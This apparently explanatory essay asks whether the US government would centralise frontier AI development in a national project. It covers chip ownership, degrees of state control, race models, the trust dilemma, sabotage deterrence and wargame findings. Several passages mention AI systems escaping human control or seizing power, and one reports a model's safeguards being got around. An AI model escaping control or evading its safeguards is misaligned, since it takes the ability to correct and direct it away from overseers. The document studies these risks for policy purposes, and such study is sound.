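# Would a government centralise AI development in a national project, and what would it take?

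## What a national AI project would be

A national AI project is a programme, started by a state, that brings a country's leading AI chips and research under one direction, whoever owns them. Writers usually compare it with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and sometimes with Apollo, which put people on the Moon. The case for such a project rests on the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economic and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Much of the debate uses a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, though authors differ on the exact threshold.

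A government that takes AI seriously can leave development to companies, set rules for them, buy shares in them, or centralise development by gathering their machines and staff into one programme. Most writing on the subject is about the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

### How companies make a frontier model, and who holds the parts

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. To make a new model, it needs a very large number of specialised chips, electricity to run them, data, and researchers who know which methods to try. In the central step, the training run, engineers start with a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, at more or less random values. A program compares the model's prediction of the next piece of a text with the real one, then adjusts the weights so that the prediction would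 have been slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks correctly. The finished weights are the model, and they are stored as a file, so anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the chips or the research.

In AI, "compute" means both the chips and the calculations they perform. Researchers measure training runs in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho 2025), a post for the research group Epoch AI, uses figures of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 4 × 10²⁶ for xAI's later Grok 3, nearly twenty times as much. To add up stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per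 second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*).

The company that uses the chips often doesn't own them. The table combines that ownership research with Epoch AI's estimates of use from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The quantities are for December 2025 and have surely grown since (OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget).

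| Developer | Chips in use, millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX |

These developers don't use most of the world's AI chips, either. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone held around 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies a total of around 20 million, of which the developers in the table were using about 30%. The rest serves other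 cloud customers and runs things like advertising and recommendation systems. Adding up median estimates is crude, but the developers' share would still be under half even with a fair amount of error, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reaches the same conclusion by a similar method.

The developers also use only part of their share for training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and about half for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI thinks experiments used more of the research and development compute than the final training runs did, at least in 2024.

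A government that took over OpenAI would get its weights, code and rental contracts, but hardly any chips. For those, it would have to deal with Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, whose data centres hold them. Google, by contrast, has its chips, weights and research teams in one corporation, but that corporation earns most of its money from other businesses. Researchers at either company could resign after a takeover.

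### The three features of a national project

"Manhattan Project for AI" is a slogan, and people use it for quite different things. Berg and Ho try to pin it down with three features:

1. The US government initiates the project.
2. It consolidates private AI resources, such as compute.
3. Total investment in compute reaches a share of gross domestic product (GDP) similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak.

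Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and Apollo's at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives roughly 0.4% for both programmes. The Apollo figures probably differ because Berg and Ho count NASA's whole budget in the year it was largest.

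Spending is no longer a good way to tell a national project from ordinary business. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 alone is about two fifths of the Manhattan figure. Berg and Ho noted that extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American firms gave about $244 billion a year, with no government involvement. The other two features therefore matter more, especially consolidation. Chips spread over five competitors can all go into one training run only if they are put under one direction, which is why Berg and Ho expected a national project to bring much larger runs forward by about two years.

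Berg and Ho's definition leaves open how secret the project would be, how far it would rely on private firms, and what it would be for. Others specify a purpose. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide, which is much more aggressive than pooling chips. Chessen and Martell instead want a public, civilian programme on the Apollo model, which would pay for research that companies neglect, expand the electricity supply and help small businesses adopt AI. Such a programme could cost as much as the Manhattan Project did without consolidating anybody's compute, in which case it would not be a national project in Berg and Ho's sense.

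### Owning a company, directing its work, deciding what it releases

Discussions of a national project usually turn to nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. In US constitutional law this would be a taking, an acquisition of private property for which the state owes just compensation. But a government might want other things from an AI company, and ownership may not be the most useful of them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a range of options and says the real dispute is over who has custody of the most capable systems, who gets access to them, and who decides on release.

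A state can own part of a company without directing its research. The US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and in June 2026 President Trump spoke warmly of part government ownership of AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. In a discussion for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby argued that a stake would mainly signal to investors that the government would make sure OpenAI got contracts. That would be valuable to the company, but it would not give officials a say over what the next training run is for.

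Direction means deciding what the researchers work on and which work gets the chips. A government can have a great deal of it without owning any shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the defence industry as an example in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Boeing and Lockheed Martin belong to their shareholders but build what the Pentagon orders. He thinks an AI project might be similar, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, with the developers merging more or less voluntarily.

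By default, an AI company decides whether to release a finished model, when, and to whom. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with a president who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because one person makes a choice that could harm millions. Gibbons adds that with AI the harm would come later and through other people's misuse. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could override a company's release decision without owning the company. It temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged ready for the public, because officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review describes the decision as improvised between the company, a cloud provider, intelligence agencies and the White House, with no settled rule about who had final authority. An executive order issued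 the same month set up a voluntary process for officials to see new models up to 30 days before release, and expressly did not create a licensing system.

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) gave its name to a middle ground in which the state controls what private AI companies do through rules, contracts and pressure rather than ownership. Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to want control only over certain things, such as cyber operations, weapons development and China's access to the technology, and to leave most commercial uses alone. On that view, owning the companies would add little besides legal and political trouble. A commenter objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would overcome the legal obstacles. Cheng and Katzke conceded that this was possible but thought officials would try lesser measures for some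 years first.

A national AI project depends mainly on whether the government directs development, rather than on whether it owns the developers. If a state owned all five developers but let them compete, each with its own chips and secrets, there would be no single project. A state could create one without owning any of them by directing all their work through contracts. Control over release alone is weaker than either arrangement, because a government that can only block models has no say in what companies build next.

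### What a convinced government would believe

People who predict a national project often say that governments will act once they are "convinced" about AI, which can mean at least three separate beliefs. The first is that the effects of AI will be large, on the scale in the definition of transformative AI. The second is that they will come soon, within a few years rather than a few decades. The third is that whoever develops such AI first will keep the advantage. The strongest form of this third belief is that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals.

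Aschenbrenner holds all of these views. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of only months could decide a war. A government project follows quite naturally from this, and he forecast one by 2027 or 2028.

It is possible to accept part of the case for a national project without accepting all of it. Chessen and Martell think AGI is vital to American security but reject the idea that it is a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence would secure victory. In their view it will be a general-purpose technology, the knowledge behind it has been spreading around the world since 2017, and the advantage will go to the country that applies it best. A government that agreed with them would spend heavily on AI but see little point in restricting access to the research. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think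 tank CNAS, examines how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China without taking a position on whether or when it will arrive, so the size of the effect and its timing can also be considered separately. An official might also expect human-level systems within two years and still think that hospitals, factories and armies will need twenty years to make much use of them.

Each belief supports a different part of the argument. Large effects justify a large budget. But if those effects are decades off, it makes more sense to spend the money on power stations, chip factories and university places, and there is no hurry to absorb companies that may not exist by then. And if a follower can catch up in a year by copying, being first is worth much less, and so are the secrecy and haste that come with a race. Evidence for one belief shouldn't count as evidence for the others.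 For example, Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help is relevant to how soon large effects might come, but has little bearing on whether an American lead would last.

People who expect AI to have enormous effects very soon may still not want a national project. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, think AI will exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks within years. They list several separate difficulties the project would have to overcome, including turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries, avoiding war and keeping control of the AI. They conclude that the attempt would be unacceptably dangerous and that governments should prepare to halt development together.

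### How the idea reached Washington

Aschenbrenner's essay made the idea widely known in 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved.

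The two specific actions the commission recommended are more modest than its headline. First, Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and should fund those contracts. Second, Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give AI-related items a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. That system is based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that also lets the president direct industrial resources for national defence. Neither action would pool the companies' chips or merge their research, so the recommendation as written lacks the second of Berg and Ho's features. It has the first and, with enough money, might have the third.

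It is also unclear what would count as finishing such a programme. In a single sentence, the commission defined AGI both as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which are very different targets. CNAS's definition, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, is easier to meet than either.

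Three months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the same comparison. On 28 February 2025 he visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the original project had enriched uranium, and said "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2", which WPLN used as the title of its report. Gibbons, writing in September 2026, quotes Wright and the commission as evidence that the nuclear comparison is now preferred to others, and thinks it is leading to bad policy. Wright was talking about the urgency of a race, and about nuclear power to supply AI with electricity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, the day's main event was a session in which scientists from nine national laboratories tried out leading models with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman stood beside Wright at the news conference. The companies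 were bringing their models to the government's scientists, but kept control of their own chips and research.

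## Deciding whether one project serves the state better than several

A government that wants more from AI companies than a day of demonstrations at Oak Ridge has to decide whether one project would serve it better than several competing ones. The case for one goes roughly like this:

1. Pooling the country's chips makes the project faster than any single company could be.
2. Once the companies have merged, they stop racing each other and cutting corners on safety.
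3. The merged project pulls further ahead of foreign rivals, and the government can spend some of that lead on going slowly when the systems become dangerous.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson went through these premises in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), which they call a rough research note. They use "centralising" to mean either merging all existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one, and "western" to mean more or less American.

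### Speed, racing and the lead

The first premise is plausible if you only count chips, as Berg and Ho did when they estimated a gain of about two years. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer teams might come up with fewer new methods. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which is central to making AI chips.

One reader who commented on the piece online thought this was the most important consideration, and that centralising would slow progress enormously. The reader gave the example of nuclear fusion, saying that many groups were trying projects and learning quickly in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after one faction persuaded governments to put the money into a few very large tokamaks (doughnut-shaped reactors). Another reader doubted that centralising caused the slowdown, because fusion needed magnets and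 materials that didn't exist yet, and suggested that the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. A co-author replied that a slowdown could count in favour of centralising for anyone who wants more time to make AI safe, but didn't want to gain that time through general incompetence.

The second premise is true almost by definition, since a single project has no domestic competitors. But the gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them. Competition also leads companies to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether these benefits outweigh the corner-cutting. The fair comparison is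 therefore between one project and several regulated ones. A reader asked which regulations Hadshar and Davidson had in mind. The most concrete one in their piece is a rule that companies must get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

The third premise is slightly paradoxical, because the US would be speeding up now in order to slow down later. Suppose it is 12 months ahead of China and pooling adds another six. If China responds by pooling its own chips and also gains six months, the lead is 12 months again, and the US has given up its competing companies without extending its lead. China might gain more than six months if it is quicker at centralising. A president who has persuaded Congress to back the project as a way to beat China will also find it hard to announce a six-month pause for safety work, however large the lead. One project would be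 easier to protect against theft, but China would also try harder to steal from it.

### A very uncertain balance

Hadshar and Davidson mainly conclude that it's very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. They are fairly confident that one project would make it harder for dangerous technology to spread and would concentrate power, but either effect could be small or large. They don't know whether it would make AI systems more or less likely to escape human control, or the US more or less likely to reach AGI before China. It also isn't obvious how to weigh these risks against each other, for example whether a country should accept a higher chance of dictatorship at home for a higher chance of beating China.

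They still lean against centralising because it would concentrate power. They haven't seen a design whose checks and balances would clearly survive once the project had become enormously powerful. They also expect the benefits to be modest, since China would speed up in response and the government could probably regulate and protect several companies well enough. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if regulation fails, if China doesn't have enough chips to respond, or if somebody comes up with a much better design for a single project.

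Commenters disputed several of these guesses. One pointed out that the conclusion depends heavily on a low probability of AI takeover, which the authors put below 10%. If AI systems seize control, it hardly matters how many people previously shared power over them. Another thought that several projects would only be as secure as the weakest of them, and that each extra project adds people who might leak secrets or spy. A third was more concerned about who would run the project, and expected the Trump administration to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers.

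So the lean against centralising depends on its authors' optimism about controlling AI and about regulation, and many people in the field share neither. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They recommend working to improve both arrangements rather than choosing between them, because they think the gap between good and bad versions of either is much larger than the gap between one project and several. A commenter added that the president and a few advisers will decide whether to centralise, while people lower down will work out how, and outsiders have a better chance of influencing the people lower down.

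### Whether it will happen anyway

Some advocates skip this comparison because they think centralisation is inevitable, so it's better to shape it early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that early shaping would be better if centralisation were inevitable, but in an appendix they reject three arguments that it is.

One argument for a single project is economies of scale. As training runs get more expensive, fewer companies can afford them, but the number can level off well above one. If AGI brought in $250 billion and cost each company $100 billion to train (invented figures), two companies could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition might also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust law discourages monopoly.

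Another argument is that the leading company will automate its own research, improve its models faster and faster, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Power would then be centralised regardless of anyone's intentions. Hadshar and Davidson are very worried about this but think governments could prevent it. Outsiders could supervise the leader's training and use of its models. The government could require it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in method). They think such measures could make the risk very low if done well. Doing them well would be hard, though, because the government would be imposing them on a company that was already increasing its lead over everyone else.

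The last argument is that national security will force the government to take over. The government will surely want to be heavily involved, but it could be involved through defence contracts or public-private partnerships. One commenter on the Forethought piece expected officials to take control of AGI projects before the technology became transformative, but didn't expect them to merge the projects. A federal agent might simply ask a company to keep the government informed, and imply that refusing would bring it trouble.

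### A small model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically the claim that fewer competitors means more safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams, so at *e* = 1 a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

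Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it expects to gain *εse/μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now riskier by *ε*, an expected loss of *ε/n*. The two balance when

*s = μ/(en)*,

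or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. At this point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the top team leads the second by *Δ*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can win by lowering its own safety to slightly below *s − Δ*, for an expected payoff of about *s − Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Catching up isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most *Δ/e*, so the leader chooses that level (again with a ceiling of 1). With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead lowers that chance to 40%. This is the simplest form of the third premise, that a lead allows more caution.

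Here is the overall chance of disaster with *μ* = 1, averaged over all possible capabilities:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Fewer teams are safer in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. (There is an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can help slightly. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.)

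Merging five companies into two national teams would leave fewer competitors, but they might well be more hostile to each other, which would weaken the case for a national project. If the companies had an enmity of 0.5 and the national teams had an enmity of 1, the merger would cut the risk from 60% to 50% with no information, but leave it at 67% with full information. However, the model doesn't account for a merged team's pooled chips, which should increase its lead and therefore its safety.

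You can also reduce enmity without merging teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits. If it gives half to causes that every team values as much as winning, enmity effectively drops from 1 to 0.5. For two teams with no information, the risk then falls from 50% to zero. They admit that a company with that much power might not keep its promise.

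A model in which everyone chooses once, and in which safety always reduces speed by the same amount, is a poor guide to actual probabilities for a government. It may also be wrong about followers, who in the full-information case give up once the lead is big enough. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. If governments behave similarly, a longer American lead might make the US more careful and China less so.

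### Why the motive for racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) examines what else follows from the two beliefs that make people want to race for superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states are well informed, act rationally and care most about survival. The paper leaves open how likely anyone is to lose control of superintelligence.

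If those beliefs are true, China's leaders hold them too. They would see an American project as a threat to China's existence and might attack it before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres, hoping to keep the war small. China would have less reason to attack if it could steal the research, but then the US would lose its advantage. The US probably couldn't hide the project, because it would need huge data centres and a great deal of power. China might also hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

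The beliefs also imply a greater danger of losing control. An advantage is only likely to be decisive if AI improves very suddenly, since otherwise rivals would keep up or step in. Sudden improvement leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and a system that can defeat any army would be among the worst things to lose control of. Even if the project succeeded, the few people running it would have the same advantage over the rest of the US.

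A supporter of racing can accept all this and still say the US has no choice. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US thinks there's a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it holds back, there's a 20% chance China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would then build it. But the same government would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

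They conclude that this is a trust dilemma and not, as people often assume, a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their trust dilemma, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. Racing is the best reply to racing, but restraint is the best reply to restraint. If *p* is the chance that the other side will hold back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint wins whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. That's why Katzke and Futerman think inspections needn't be perfect, especially as big data centres are hard to hide. (They concede that training spread over many sites would be harder to check.)

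The argument's weak point is the value of 2 it gives to winning alone. If that value were 9, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would cooperate, and if it were above 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The argument should therefore persuade someone who thinks winning alone would be nearly as bad as losing, but an official who expects no attack and no trouble controlling the AI will choose a higher number. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that people exaggerate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

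Five private companies would be just as dangerous to China as a national project if they reached superintelligence, so none of this is really an argument for having several projects. A national project would, however, make US intentions unmistakable.

### The threat of sabotage

China might respond by sabotaging the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat already exists and could even keep the peace. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. In their account, a state won't seek dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to degrade its training runs covertly and, if that fails, to attack its data centres.

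They use the idea to argue against an American Manhattan Project. They picture the government using the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the desert, staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites would spot it easily and missiles could reach it. China wouldn't wait to find out whether the US would dominate it or lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that the extreme centralisation needed to keep secrets would leave the project more exposed to a single attack. On vulnerability to attack, at least, several companies with scattered data centres have a clear advantage over one big site.

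Barnett and Scher think such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and could damage it. If a country buried its data centres or spread them out, its rivals would lose the ability to damage them, and so would have a reason to strike early. The precedents Barnett and Scher list include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These show that states do sabotage each other's programmes, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the Allies were already at war with Germany. The US considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it.

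It's also hard to say what would count as a bid for dominance. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a large training run looks much like the one before it. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the thresholds for escalation among the problems with no tidy solution. They recommend that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what goes on inside them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

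### What people do when they play it out

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, an exercise in which the research organisation RAND put a version of this decision to players. RAND ran it six times. The players act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council, and advise the president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players first hear from the intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed the threshold to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

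Players suggested several measures that would leave AI companies separate. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to check technical claims itself, since both the Chinese deadline and the company's announcement depended on such claims. They also wanted a settled framework for working with AI companies as the technology became more powerful.

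Beyond that, the players split, mostly according to what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players gave nearly opposite advice based on the same facts, so a government's beliefs about first-mover advantage and safety may matter more to its decision than news of a rival programme.

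The exercise can't show whether China would launch such a programme, because the designers wrote it into the scenario, or how China would react to an American takeover, because no one plays China. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential*, a companion report on a different scenario, that sessions last two hours and involve 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. They think games are useful for finding out which factors matter in a poorly understood problem, but that RAND would need many more runs of a scenario before judging which policies were best. Girven, writing for the same team after 52 runs of nine scenarios, says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of runs.

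In the game Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn they choose policies and decide which AI research to fund, openly or in secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. Races tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Companies usually cooperated only when governments pushed them to, through nationalisation, which was easier in China, or partnership, which was easier in the US. Deception was common even when agreements were in place.

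Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that a state losing the race might attack. Citing them is reasonable, but they aren't strong evidence. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the results of players' moves and then co-wrote the review, and they acknowledge the bias this could introduce. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to. When a team tried to nationalise a company, a facilitator decided what happened, and the facilitators did this in different ways. So the finding that nationalisation is easier in China may partly reflect what three well-informed facilitators already believed about China.

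## Choosing how much control to take

Outside such games, nationalising a company is only one of a government's options, and most of the others leave the companies in private hands. The table lists them roughly in order of how much control they give the state. The last column is the most debatable, since a measure that can be repealed with one signature may still have permanent effects.

| Option | What the state gains | What stays in private hands | How easily a later government can undo it |
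|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | Knowledge of large training runs and of what new models can do | All the decisions | Easily, by no longer asking |
| A say over release | Power to delay or block a model | Research, and use of models inside the company | It can lift a block in a day, but can't recall published weights |
| Priority contracts and classified work | Assured access, and models built for the state's purposes | Ownership and most commercial work | Contracts expire, but by then each side may depend on the other |
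| Part ownership | A share of the profits, and sometimes votes | Day-to-day management | It can sell the shares |
| A single project run by contractors | Direction of the research and the pooled chips | Ownership of the companies | With difficulty, once teams and secrets have merged |
| Outright nationalisation | Everything the company owns | Chips the company rents, and staff who leave | It can sell the company, but may not get the staff back |

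Rules near the top of the table can grow into much stronger ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a company that has to notify the government before a large training run might later have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval. Auditors could look for secret runs, without learning anything about the computation itself, by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run.

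Testing arrangements can also disappear quickly. Semafor reported that after the June 2026 executive order on voluntary review, officials told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop its similar work while they implemented the order.

Contracts give the state more control, but a contractor can refuse some uses. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems while ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected, and they fell out in early 2026. The Cairo Review argues that disputes like this make nationalisation plausible, because a state that can't do without a model won't want its supplier to have a veto over its use.

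### Control that tightens by steps

The idea of soft nationalisation includes a forecast that Washington will add measures one at a time as AI becomes more important to national security, and will take ownership only as a last resort. Companies such as Google and Meta have tied their AI work so closely to the rest of their business that it would be hard to separate, and American officials tend to believe that private competition put the country ahead.

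Some of those lesser measures would give the government a lot of control. It could station permanent liaisons inside the companies, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants. It could run them through a joint committee like the War Industries Board of the First World War, or choose their directors and executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. If a company were under all of these measures, its shareholders would still own it but would no longer control it. The forecast is therefore a bit too hard to get wrong, since almost anything short of a purchase would count as soft nationalisation.

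The Cairo Review's version is more specific. It expects the US to begin with visibility, meaning compulsory reporting, testing and disclosure of large computing clusters. Conditional permission comes next, with official access to training runs, limits on who may use certain models, and a government say over dangerous capabilities. After that comes operational integration, in which companies do classified development, depend on defence contracts and let the government direct some of their computing capacity. Nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis intervenes. Four triggers could move Washington to operational integration or beyond:

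1. A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that general release is unsafe.
2. Officials find out too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a release, or can't evaluate it independently.
3. The armed forces come to rely on frontier models, for example for targeting or strategic warning, and demand assured access and a right to override the company.
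4. A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or signs that a rival has combined frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

The triggers are so loosely defined that it's hard to say whether any has happened. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability, which the Cairo Review counts as an early version of the first trigger. Reports in June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks suggest that the third had begun too.

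The stages haven't come in order, either. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to restrict a model while early access to new models was still officially voluntary. The Cairo Review itself suggests that control may advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. It also warns that each intervention makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who worry that the US government might cut them off.

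### What half-measures leave in place

The obvious objection to stopping partway is that the companies would go on racing each other, and spies would still have several targets.

The objection about racing is right for most of the options. Reporting lets officials watch the race but doesn't slow it. A say over release does little to slow a company that keeps a model for its own researchers to use in building the next one. Contracts give the companies something else to compete for. Part ownership could make the racing worse, because the government would make money when the companies grew faster. Approval before training is the exception, since it lets officials hold back every company at once.

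The objection is weaker on security. Belfield explains why companies won't choose to protect themselves properly. Keeping out a hostile state's spies could mean windowless rooms, intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and no personal phones, which would put off recruits and slow research. But if the government imposed the same rules on every company and helped them comply, no company would lose ground to a domestic rival. Davidson and Hadshar think companies might well meet very high standards, given how much money is at stake. They add that one enormous project could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined.

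Strict regulation of several companies requires a government that can write and enforce the rules, but Davidson and Hadshar note that a good single project would also depend on the government doing its job well. A government too weak to regulate five companies would be poorly suited to running a project that merged them.

### The 2026 argument about shares

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in 2025. The idea became much more prominent in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Sanders argued that humanity should share the wealth because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge.

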